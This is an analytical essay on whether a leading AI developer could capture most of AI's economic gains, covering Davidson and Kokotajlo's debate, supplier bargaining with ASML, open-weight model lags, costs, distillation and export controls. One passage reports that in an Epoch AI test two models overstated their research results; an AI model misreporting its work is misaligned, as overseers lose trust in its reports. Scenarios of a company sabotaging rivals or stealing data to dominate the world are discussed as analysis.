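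Davidson takes copying more seriously. The leader has to discover new technology, while others can buy a product, take it apart and start from there. He points out that OpenAI made its o1 reasoning model easier to reproduce just by announcing it with a graph of its performance. A developer that sells access to a model also lets customers train their own models on its outputs (distillation). To prevent this copying, a government would have to block sales that its own companies badly want to make, because AI would be most valuable when combined with workers, factories and raw materials, most of which are abroad. In Davidson's example, workers in Germany follow instructions from American AI to convert existing factories to make robots. If several AI companies compete for that business, the German firms could keep most of the gains. A single AI company could charge monopoly prices and keep most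 of the gains, but the robots and the knowledge of how to make them would still be in Germany.

A bloc that outgrew the rest of the world would also set a precedent. If 51 people out of 100 could leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresaw this might refuse to form the first bloc. Davidson is not persuaded, because a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and if the bloc were a single country, its government could stop part of the country from breaking away.

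Even a temporary lead could have permanent effects if the leader used it to claim unowned resources. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so whoever first collected the rest would have an economy far larger than any on Earth. Davidson doesn't know whether a country with 60% of world output could claim much more than 60% of the resources in space. If it couldn't, claiming them would preserve its lead but not extend it.

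A leader could also outgrow everyone without being able to dominate them. Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, pointed out to Davidson that the American economy is about 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet nuclear weapons prevent the United States from imposing its will there. Davidson accepted that he had overlooked this, but replied that a country so far ahead would probably find a way to disable its rivals' weapons. The objection matters less to the question of who gets the gains, because a firm could become enormously rich without being able to command a nuclear state.

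### From a country to a company

Davidson's appendix applies the argument to a single company, and he calls its success unlikely but "surprisingly plausible". The company would first need a monopoly on the most capable AI. It might get one by automating AI research first and then advancing rapidly while others still relied on people. It could use its temporary lead to buy most of the world's AI chips, or it could sabotage its rivals or lobby for rules that favour it.

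A monopoly on AI would give the company nearly all of the world's mental labour but few machines, buildings or vehicles. Davidson estimates that the world's productive physical capital is worth about $400 trillion, or four times the gross world product of about $100 trillion. The company could not buy more than half of that, even if it spent $1 trillion a year. It would have to build robots and factories that make more robots and factories, and overtake the rest of the world before another developer caught up. Davidson generously assumes that it starts with $1 trillion of such capital and has nine months. If the capital doubles every month, it grows to $1 trillion × 2⁹ = $512 trillion.

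| Time for capital to double | Capital after nine months | Time to reach $400 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $512 trillion | 9 months |
| 2 months | $23 trillion | 17 months |
| 3 months | $8 trillion | 26 months |
| 1 year | $1.7 trillion | 8.6 years |

The result depends almost entirely on the doubling time. Davidson's own estimate for the period just after AI matches human abilities was about a year. At that rate, the company would have less than 0.5% of the world's capital when its rivals arrived. A commenter pointed out that the company could begin with a doubling time of 2.4 months if that time then halved after every three doublings.

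Davidson later decided that he had started the clock too early. He now starts it at the end of a software intelligence explosion, a period in which AI keeps improving AI without needing more chips. By then, the company would have much more capable AI and would have had more time to experiment with robots. It would still have to overtake the others before they caught up in AI, because with equally good AI and more factories, they would produce more, learn more from doing so, and stay ahead. In his simple model, the most plausible route to overtaking the others combines a six-month lead, about $250 billion of physical capital, and a robot population that doubles in a month and then faster still. He would still bet against the company, though less confidently than before.

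A company has one advantage over a country in keeping its technology to itself. Many American firms would want to sell technology abroad even if their government wanted to keep it at home, whereas a single firm can refuse any sale that would help its rivals.

### Could ASML hold out for a better offer?

Davidson debated these points at length in the comments with Daniel Kokotajlo, who is identifiable because he cited the 2019 argument about slow takeoffs as his own. Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher who led the team that wrote *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which a fictional developer called OpenBrain automates AI research. In that debate, he argued that a company with superintelligent AI, meaning AI far better than people at almost everything, could outgrow the rest of the world through trade. It would sell profitable products such as drugs, films and software, and spend the proceeds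 on raw materials and labour for its own robot industry. It would keep its best AI and industrial technology for itself and sell only the second best, which would still be far better than anything its rivals could offer.

Davidson expected copying to speed up along with everything else. Kokotajlo replied that even if AI was designing new machines 100 times faster, people would still take months to understand one, and their copies would be obsolete by the time they were ready. Davidson answered that the copiers would have AI too, perhaps from a developer six months behind. Kokotajlo responded that at 100 times the normal pace, six months is like 50 years. Davidson granted that in an explosion like the one in *AI 2027*, a six-month lead might be equivalent to having 1,000 times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast and much more cleverly. He thought followers could still catch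 up if the explosion in software ended years before the one in industry.

He then brought up the suppliers' bargaining power. The Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of those chips. A leader in a hurry would need their help, and they might demand a large share of the gains in return. ASML could refuse a poor offer, wait six months and work with the second-placed developer instead.

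An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose the leader and ASML could make $1 trillion by working together now, and they split equally whatever they gain over having no deal.

| Situation | ASML without a deal | Leader without a deal | ASML with a deal | Leader with a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A follower would soon pay for ASML's help | $600bn | $100bn | $750bn | $250bn |
| No follower is coming | $0 | $100bn | $450bn | $550bn |
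| No follower is coming, and the leader can quickly replace ASML | $0 | $900bn | $50bn | $950bn |

If a follower is on the way, ASML takes three quarters of the total. The leader takes almost everything only if ASML has nobody else to work with and the leader barely needs ASML.

Kokotajlo thought the leader could become that independent by stealing ASML's data, buying the company, hiring away its staff or offering its suppliers enough money to build rival machines in less than six months. Davidson doubted this. ASML already guards against theft by keeping data on computers with no internet connection, and some of its knowledge exists only in people's heads. It also built its factories from many years of its suppliers' output, so a new customer of those suppliers would face many months of delay. Other steps in chipmaking also depend on a few firms, although Davidson thought ASML had the strongest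 position. He called sabotage Kokotajlo's best argument, because if the leader could stop every other developer for years, ASML would have no other developer to wait for.

Besides dealing with ASML, the leader would have to buy chips, electricity, minerals, land and factories, rent laboratories, and pay people to do physical work until its robots could replace them. Many sellers compete to supply most of these, so each would have less bargaining power than ASML, as Kokotajlo noted. But a leader short of time would be buying huge quantities quickly, which would push prices up. Kokotajlo added that the sellers' money might not be worth much in the end. Once the leader's industry had outgrown everyone else's, the leader could refuse to sell them its best AI or machines at any price. They could still trade with one another, so their money would buy food or houses but not a share in the new industry.

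Davidson thought the disagreement depended on how far the software explosion would go, how fast robots and factories could multiply when it ended, how long the leader would be the only developer with superintelligent AI, and whether it could take nearly all the gains from trade with the companies it needed. The answers are related. A larger software explosion would probably give the leader better robots, a longer monopoly and more skill at negotiating. Multiplying the four probabilities as if they were independent would therefore underestimate the chance of near-total capture by this route, but such capture would still require all four answers to favor the leader.

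### How much a scenario can show

*AI 2027* directly influenced the debate. Kokotajlo used its figures for research speed to estimate how badly a six-month delay would hurt. In the scenario, the leader's research was about 100 times as fast as it had been six months earlier. That number came from the scenario's assumptions, so anyone who accepts them should expect a short delay to be devastating, but it is not evidence that they are true. Kokotajlo described the scenario's account of industrial growth as an "extremely unconfident best guess".

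Scenarios are more useful for working out what would have to be true for a claim to hold than for estimating how likely it is. Writing one turns the vague idea that a leader "takes everything" into questions about doubling times, delays and suppliers, some of which people can check. But a detailed story feels more likely than a vague one, even though every added detail makes it less likely, and writers can easily miss an event that would change the outcome. Writers also revise their estimates. On Lawfare's podcast, Kokotajlo discussed why he had already changed his mind about how likely governments are to adopt the plan in a later scenario, *AI 2040*.

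By November 2026, part of the *AI 2027* scenario could be checked against events. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that the speed-up in AI research was several months ahead of the scenario's, which supports its early chapters. The later chapters, in which robots build an economy of their own, are still untested, and the company in Davidson's appendix depends on such an economy.

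### Whether AI research already gives the leader a growing lead

The evaluation group METR measures AI capability by how long a skilled person would need to do the same tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the length of tasks that models complete with a 50% success rate is doubling about every 3.6 months. That length was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. At that pace, they would reach a full working month in nine or ten months. Daniel Kokotajlo thinks models that can do month-long coding tasks could probably automate AI research (*Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*).

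The 27-hour figure applies to tasks with checkable answers, and research also takes judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

AI models have also struggled with invention. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked models to come up with a training method as good as one that people had recently published and that the models had never seen. In the human method, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The models spent thousands of dollars on experiments, but GPT-5.6 Sol achieved only 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 only 2%, and both overstated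 their results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports a similar pattern in two case studies. In each, AI agents worked for six days on the central question of an unpublished paper. They did all the engineering without help, but the paper's own authors rejected the results.

These are small tests, and models have improved since. They also do not rule out a large effect on the pace of research, since AI can speed up a project without being able to run it. Between August and October 2026, METR examined internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR's main estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI help accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. The estimated speed-up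 ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks.

If engineering takes up half of a research project's time and AI reduces that to almost nothing, the project takes half as long. Better AI engineering cannot speed it up further, because people still have to do the other half. Epoch AI's results are therefore compatible with a doubled pace and a slowdown soon afterwards. METR, however, found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

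METR's findings changed Davidson's view of the timing of full automation more than his view of an intelligence explosion. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) describes a loop in which better models supply more research labour, the labour adds to the total research effort, and the effort produces better models. Davidson now considers the first link much stronger than he had thought, and he expects full automation sooner. He changed his view of the second link only slightly, because researchers also need chips for their experiments. A doubled pace rules out the claim that a chip shortage would block any speed-up, but the shortage could still limit progress later.

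None of this yet shows that the leader is pulling away, because followers also use AI in their research. If a leader is six months ahead and its AI doubles its pace of research, the follower's AI will do the same six months later, when it reaches the same level. By then the gap will have grown from six months' progress at the old pace to 12 months' progress. But the follower will now be able to make that much progress in six months, so it will still be six months behind. Customers would pay more for the bigger difference in quality, so automated research could make the lead more profitable without making it last longer.

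The lead would lengthen in time only if something kept followers from speeding up in the same way. METR's estimate of the speed-up falls from 2 to 1.4 when it includes other developers' models. That could mean Anthropic has accelerated more than the rest, but the range of estimates is so wide that the difference could also be measurement noise. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI has described a similar acceleration in its own work.

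There is better evidence that developers keep their ideas secret. Before METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to the report, the company said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This fits Kokotajlo's picture of leading companies that use public research but keep their own discoveries secret. But companies in most industries guard trade secrets, and few pull steadily ahead of their competitors.

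METR had only limited access to Anthropic's unreleased models, so outsiders cannot say how far ahead these models are of those on sale. A gap of some months would not be suspicious in itself, because developers need time to test a new model for dangerous abilities and may not have enough chips to offer it to everyone. Releasing a model only to selected customers could also allow time for testing and limit the chips needed, and it would make distillation easier to detect. The leading developers still sell very capable models to the public. A developer following the strategy Kokotajlo describes would let the gap between its private and public models widen year after year and start using the private ones to run its own drug companies, chip designers or factories.

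## Costs and imitation: how long a lead lasts

A developer can charge monopoly prices only until a rival sells something nearly as good. The monopoly may last only a few months if rivals can copy the leader cheaply, but it may never end if a rival system costs too much to build.

### The case that AI is a natural monopoly

In 2022 the legal scholar Tejas Narechania argued that machine learning has the cost structure of a natural monopoly, meaning a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two or more could. He and Ganesh Sitaraman returned to the subject in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024). A developer pays a large sum to train a model and then very little for each answer, so its average cost keeps falling as it gains customers. Economists write the condition for a natural monopoly as

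C(Q1 + Q2) < C(Q1) + C(Q2),

where C(Q) is the cost of producing a quantity Q, and Q1 and Q2 are the amounts that two separate firms would produce. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train, and answering all the customers' questions costs another $5 billion. One firm would spend $6 billion. Two firms that each trained a model and shared the customers would spend $7 billion.

Narechania also expects popularity to improve the product. The first developer in a market collects data from real customers before anyone else does. It can use the data to train a better model, which attracts more customers and brings in more data.

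Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, add several advantages of size. A developer can adapt one model to law, medicine and programming, spreading the training cost over many industries. AI chips are scarce, and by one estimate Nvidia had 98% of the market for data-centre graphics chips in early 2024. The few people who know how to build leading models like to work where there are plenty of chips and talented colleagues, so a newcomer has to pay them extra to move. Large technology companies have private stores of emails, videos and posts, while many websites now block the programs that collect text for training. Many users also stay with the first product they try.

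Online platforms had some of the same features. Many companies entered those markets and lost money for years before a few survivors began to earn monopoly profits. Korinek and Vipra consider this a risk for AI, but found fierce competition at the time of writing. In September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. By November 2024, 16 developers had models that beat the original GPT-4 on a popular leaderboard. One of them, xAI, had reached third place within 17 months of its founding.

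### Whether training costs keep rivals out

In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that training is cheap compared with the size of the market. They put the cost of training GPT-5 at perhaps $1 billion and of running ChatGPT at around $5 billion, while OpenAI expected 2025 revenue of more than $13 billion.

The formal condition still holds with these figures. If training costs F and each answer costs c, then C(Q) = F + cQ, and two firms always spend F more than one firm would. But Goldstein and Salib's figures show that the duplicated spending is modest (14% of the two firms' combined costs in the example above) and that market revenue could cover it. With $10 billion of revenue and $5 billion of running costs, the remaining $5 billion would be enough to train five such models.

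That calculation assumes prices stay where they are. If the two firms' products were identical, competition would push the price down to running costs, and neither firm would recover what it spent on training. A firm that foresaw this would not enter, however large the market was. A big market can therefore support several developers only if their products differ or if each is sometimes ahead.

Training budgets have grown enormously since those figures. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Nobody has published the cost of a single leading training run from 2026, but older figures allow a rough guess. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate of $130 million for the computing used to train Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023 and report that such costs had been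 tripling each year. At that rate, a run in 2026 would cost about $3.8 billion.

Patience (2026), in *Patience on AI*, reports that Anthropic's revenue for the same quarter was $16.8 billion, or $67 billion a year. A $3.8 billion training run would cost about 6% of that annual revenue. Goldstein and Salib's figures, $1 billion out of $13 billion, imply 8%. The market has grown at least as fast as the cost of a training run, so this part of their argument still holds.

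But a developer that wants to match the leader must pay for much more than one training run. AI developers use most of the computing they buy for experiments, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Anthropic does not publish how it divides its computing between research and serving customers. If half went to research, Anthropic would be spending $20 billion a year on it, or 30% of its revenue. A rival with a tenth of Anthropic's customers would have to spend three times its own revenue to match that. It could do so only with money from investors or another business, such as Google's advertising.

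Costs at the frontier are therefore a serious barrier to small firms, though Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all paid them. Korinek and Vipra thought that how many firms survived would depend on whether investment or the market grew faster. Anthropic's spending on computing has been growing about fourfold a year. Its revenue rose 45% in the third quarter, a pace that would more than quadruple it in a year. So far, costs have not grown faster than the market.

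Matching an older model is much cheaper. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate that the cost of training a model to a given standard halves every eight months, so after two years it would be an eighth of what it was. They compare AI to a railway whose track halves in price every eight months, so that a second company could wait a few years and then lay its own line for very little.

Goldstein and Salib's main example is the Chinese developer DeepSeek. OpenAI spent over $100 million training GPT-4, the best model of 2023. In late 2024 DeepSeek reported that it had trained a better model, V3, for just over $5 million. Critics objected that this figure left out DeepSeek's earlier research. Goldstein and Salib accept this but reply that OpenAI's figure leaves out its research too, and that other developers can now repeat DeepSeek's work for about $5 million. This reply is convincing for a developer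 content to sell a model as good as V3. But a developer that wants to stay within a few months of the leader has to keep paying for research, because the model it must match keeps changing.

### Computing power, user data and differences between products

Goldstein and Salib also argue that a follower with far fewer chips gives up little quality. As developers use more computing power to train a model, its errors in predicting text fall according to a power law:

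error = a × (computing power)^(−b).

Suppose b is 0.05. A follower with a tenth of the leader's computing power then makes about 12% more errors (10^0.05 ≈ 1.12). The leader would need about a million times (2^20) as much computing power to halve its own errors.

But customers pay for finished work, and a small difference in error rates can matter a great deal. If a task has 100 steps and any mistake ruins it, a system that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 37% of tasks. At 98%, it completes only 13%. The power law is therefore a poor guide to how much more customers would pay for the leader's model. In the same essay, Epoch AI considers computing power the biggest factor in which companies can compete at the frontier.

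Goldstein and Salib have a stronger case on user data. Since late 2024, developers have made much of their progress through reinforcement learning in which a model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, and the training strengthens the reasoning that led to right answers. Engineers must invent the problems and build virtual environments for them, but they need little data from users' conversations. Too much training on what users like can make a model worse, as OpenAI found when one version of GPT-4o began to flatter people. Korinek and Vipra had already concluded that user data was not the main source of improvement.

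Goldstein and Salib allow that user data could become important again if AI has to learn physical jobs. They imagine a model learning an electrician's work by watching through a camera and telling a person what to do. A leader whose system already worked in thousands of homes would have data on faults its rivals had never encountered. For now, reinforcement learning has mostly replaced one barrier with another, since training environments are also a fixed cost.

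Their last argument is that products differ. One customer may prefer Claude for programming and another ChatGPT for mathematics, and some will pay for both, so no single firm can serve everyone best. Even a higher test score may not win customers over. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports tests run at the research firm SemiAnalysis, on which Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, may score higher than Anthropic's Fable 5. The firm's staff still prefer Fable for daily work, partly because of the tools Anthropic has built around it. Such preferences help several developers survive, but they also let each one charge loyal customers more than cost.

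### How far behind the followers are

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been about four months behind the best closed ones, on average, since January. (Customers can use closed models only through the developer or its partners.) The estimate uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into a single score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available, found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better than it, and counted the time since that date as the lag.

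The scores are uncertain, so Epoch AI recalculated them many times from random samples of the test results. It treated an open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead of the closed model in at least 5% of these samples. This generous rule can count two models as level even when their scores differ as much as those of Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, which scored 151.6, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had scored 153.5 the previous November. If an open-weight model's best estimate must be higher than the closed model's, the average lag grows to six months.

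These figures probably overstate how long the leader has a capability to itself, because closed rivals usually catch up sooner than open-weight models do. On the same index, three developers reached almost the same score within eight weeks. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 156.6 in February 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 156.1 two weeks later, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 156.2 in mid-April. The open-weight lag instead indicates when the price of a capability can fall close to the cost of computing.

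The open-weight figures may be too low in other respects. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, whose questions are secret, perhaps because their developers train harder for the public ones. *How far behind are open models*, a comparison of 17 tests, puts the lag at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers also finish models before releasing them, and Cloutier and colleagues report that OpenAI completed GPT-4's training 218 days before its release. That delay matters mainly if the developer uses the model internally in the meantime.

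The lag also varies by subject. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of IKEA furniture assembly. For hacking skills, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives a lag of four to seven months for recent models, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a lag of six to seven months, using a different set of tests and a newer model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai.

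It is unclear whether followers are catching up. Epoch AI's estimate of the average lag has risen slightly from three months, its earlier figure for January 2023 to October 2025. Cloutier and colleagues found that the lag is shrinking. They divided the history of language models into three periods and measured how long open-weight models took to match the first important closed model of each. The lag was 8.5 months for models that reason at length before answering. For models that work as agents, it was 4.8 months behind Claude Opus 4.5 and six months behind GPT-5.2. They conclude that the lag halves with every period, but this trend has only three points and depends on which model they chose as the start of each period.

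Even a steady lag can be misleading, because it measures how long ago the leader reached the follower's present level. A leader's monopoly on its newest abilities depends on how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. The blogger scaling01 draws this distinction in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, and the two periods differ if one side is improving faster.

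Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that closed models were 4.4 months ahead of open-weight models on METR's measure of task length, which meant they could handle tasks 1.74 times as long. That length was doubling every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. By a rough calculation, if those rates continued, open-weight models would reach the closed models' present level in only about 3.1 months. But if closed models were improving at METR's newer rate for the best public models, a doubling every 3.6 months, open-weight models would be falling slightly further behind.

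### Recent open-weight releases

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated how far several important open-weight models were behind closed models when their developers published the weights. For each one, he counted the days since a closed model on public sale had first reached the same score on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

| Open-weight model | Developer | Days behind at release |
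|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon | 175 |

After its release, a model falls one day further behind each day until a better one replaces it. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November 2026, and 93 days behind on 3 December. The average lag therefore depends on both how often followers release new models and how good each one is.

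Companies outside China have also been publishing strong models. In October 2026 Meta released Muse Wonder, a closed model that Patience places at the frontier. Three days later it published the weights of another model, Muse Spark Open, which Patience reports runs on two desktop computers and which Meta calls the most capable American open-weight model. He thinks Muse Spark Open will be good enough for many customers Meta might have charged for Muse Wonder. Later that month the French company Mistral published the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4, according to The Next Web's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026).

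Amazon followed with Ergo on 1 December. On Amazon's own coding test, Ergo passed 65% of tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85%, but Ergo cost a tenth as much, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). If an attempt costs $10 with Opus and $1 with Ergo, retries succeed as often as first attempts, and a computer can check the results for free, then a success costs about $12 with Opus and $1.50 with Ergo. If an engineer has to spend $30 checking each attempt, a success costs about $47 with either model. If checking costs more than that, Opus is cheaper. Anthropic could also still charge a high price for any tasks that Ergo would fail however often it tried.

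### What falling costs do to a leader's profits

The price of a given ability keeps falling after a follower arrives. In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) calculated the lowest cost of reaching particular scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games. Since 2023, that cost has fallen by about 47% every quarter, or about 13-fold each year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 cost about 30 cents a question to score 75% on a test of PhD-level science. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for about 0.04 cents a question. According to Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, the cost of AI is falling about four times as fast as the cost of DNA sequencing fell.

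How fast the price of using a model falls depends heavily on the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates that range from a threefold fall each year on one mathematics test to a thousandfold fall for some levels of performance. The cost of training a model is separate, and by Goldstein and Salib's figure it falls less than threefold a year.

Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, concludes that open-weight models threaten the leaders less than it might seem, because the leaders' own models are becoming cheaper as well as better. The science test supports him, since OpenAI made both the expensive model and the cheap one. But a leader can keep its customers without keeping the surplus. If a leader and a follower both cut their cost for an old task from $5 to 40 cents, the leader may keep every customer, but it cannot charge much more than 40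 cents, so nearly all of the extra surplus goes to users.

Open-weight models can be much cheaper than closed models on tasks that both can do. AISI compared the costs of pairs of models on hacking tasks that both models always solved. In one pair, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 a task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In another, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. These are list prices, so some of the difference may be profit that Anthropic would give up if it had to.

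### What could lengthen the lag

The leader could make it harder for followers to train on its models' answers, which is called distillation. Many followers have much less computing power than the leaders. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. Distillation can make up some of the difference for followers, and Anthropic has accused MiniMax, Moonshot and DeepSeek of distilling Claude. In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a developer reach similar abilities with several times less computing power, which would cover part of a tenfold gap.

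Distillation works less well as the copy gets smaller. DeepSeek's R1 model scored 80% on a mathematics competition. When DeepSeek used R1 to train smaller models, one with 32 billion parameters scored 73%, but one with 1.5 billion scored 29%. A follower also has to do its own reinforcement learning to get reliable reasoning across many kinds of work. Even a perfectly effective ban on distillation might therefore only slow followers down. According to Interconnects, a newsletter on AI models, distillation from American models contributed little to Kimi K3, which did well mainly because Moonshot had improved its data, algorithms and training environments.

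Distillation is hard to detect because a follower can collect a useful amount of text while looking like an ordinary large customer. A developer could train a copy of R1 on about 4 billion tokens, and Epoch AI reports that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. The surest defence is to withhold the best model or sell it only to selected customers.

Secrecy about methods also helps the leader. Korinek and Vipra note that most developers published their designs openly before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, but have since stopped because of competition. Even so, rivals can often reproduce a result once they know it is possible. Within months of o1's release, several other developers had produced reasoning models, sometimes with much less computing power. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven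 months of its release.

Copying still takes time. A follower that understood a new method on the day of its release might need three months to train a model with it, while the leader continued to improve. If the leader kept the method secret and the follower needed another three months to discover it, the lag would be six months. Automated research could help both sides find methods faster.

The United States government has tried to slow Chinese developers by restricting their access to chips. Many got around earlier rules by renting computing power abroad. Since 19 November 2026, companies have needed a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese firms, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026). The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten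 Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources who say that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to computing power abroad.

Longer gaps between releases would increase a follower's average lag. If a follower's model is two months behind at release and its next one comes six months later, the lag grows from two months to eight and averages five. If the next one comes a year later, the lag grows from two months to 14 and averages eight. The true effect could be larger, since a developer with fewer chips would probably also be further behind on the day of release.

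Enforcement of export controls on chips may be weak. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that trade data suggest smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia. Chinese companies are also designing their own chips, although Epoch AI did not expect the gap in computing power to narrow much within two or three years.

Even if the rule succeeded completely, it would not give one American company a monopoly. By Raschka's measure, if Chinese models had vanished on 3 December, the best remaining open-weight model would have been Ergo, which was 177 days behind the leader, compared with 93 days for Kimi. Customers would have waited about three months longer for a free alternative. The rule would not slow OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, which usually trail one another by much less, so it protects American developers as a group far more than whichever of them is ahead.

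The most abrupt change would come if companies stopped publishing their weights. Companies have switched between open and closed models before. In 2024 Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay in favour of open models, but Meta later turned towards closed ones and now offers both. Alibaba has moved towards closed releases, while Baidu abandoned its commitment to closed models after DeepSeek's success with R1. No company has to give away a model that cost billions of dollars, and a follower that catches up with the leader has more to gain from charging for its model.

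If a follower closed its model, it would still compete with the leader, so the lag might not change, but the price would. Once a model's weights are public, dozens of computing companies can sell access to it and push the price down to their costs. A closed follower sets its own price and may prefer to charge slightly less than the leader. Published weights also stay public, so if every company stopped releasing them tomorrow, customers could keep using Kimi K3.1 Pro for as long as they liked. However, the leader would face less and less competition on new tasks.

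### What a six-month lead is worth

Suppose AI learns to do a task that will be useful for ten years and is worth the same each year. If the leader takes the entire surplus for six months and nothing afterwards, it keeps 0.5/10, or 5%, of the task's total value. The share changes if the value is spread unevenly over the ten years.

| How the task's value changes over ten years | Share that falls in the first six months |
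|---|---|
| Grows by 30% a year | 1% |
| Stays the same | 5% |
| Stays the same, with later years discounted at 10% a year | 8% |
| Halves every six months | 50% |
| Halves every three months | 75% |

Most office work probably belongs near the top of the table, since companies will need their contracts checked every year and take time to adopt new tools. But some tasks are worth much more to whoever does them first. A trader who can predict a company's results gains nothing once everyone else can predict them too. If nearly all of a task's value falls within the first six months, the leader can take nearly all of it before a follower arrives in the seventh.

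A short lead can also produce a longer monopoly. Suppose the leader uses its six-month lead to design and patent the best new batteries. Rivals would soon have AI that could find the same designs, but the patents would keep them from selling those batteries for up to 20 years. The leader would have to test the designs in laboratories before rivals caught up, so this strategy works best where experiments are quick.

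The 5% figure follows a single task through its life. A leader that stays six months ahead keeps adding new tasks, and in a fast-growing market the newest ones could account for much of the surplus at any given time. If the total surplus grows by a factor of g each year, and all of that growth comes from new abilities, the share that comes from abilities the follower does not yet have is

1 − 1/g^L,

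where L is the lag in years.

| Yearly growth of the surplus | Lag of 4 months | Lag of 6 months | Lag of 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 5% | 9% |
| Doubles | 21% | 29% | 50% |
| Grows tenfold | 54% | 68% | 90% |

These are upper limits on the leader's capture share if it earns nothing from older abilities. Much of the growth in real markets comes from people adopting tools that already exist, which followers can also sell. The leader would also rarely capture all the surplus from new tasks. With a single price and linear demand, it would capture half, which reduces the 29% to about 15%. But a developer with a one-year lead could still capture close to half the total surplus while that surplus grew tenfold each year. Its share would fall to a few per cent once growth slowed to 10% a year.

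## Market data: how far customers can switch, bargain or do without

Customers can put pressure on an AI developer by switching to a rival, using several suppliers at once, or building their own system. A law firm that pays $25 for a contract check can move to a follower's system if the leader raises its price. If the firm already uses both systems, it can move the work the same day, which makes its threat to leave more believable. A large firm can also download an open-weight model, adapt it to its own contracts and run it on its own computers. This costs a lot at the start but little per check, so it suits customers with many checks to do.

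If one developer were far ahead, switching, using several suppliers and building its own system would each protect a customer less on tasks that only the leader's AI could do. The first two help only when another supplier can do the work acceptably. A system the customer had already built would keep running, but it wouldn't improve unless someone published a better model. To train a system as good as the leader's, the customer would have to catch up with the leader in AI development. The customer could still refuse to buy and instead hire people, use older AI or leave the task undone.

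### How customers respond to new models and prices

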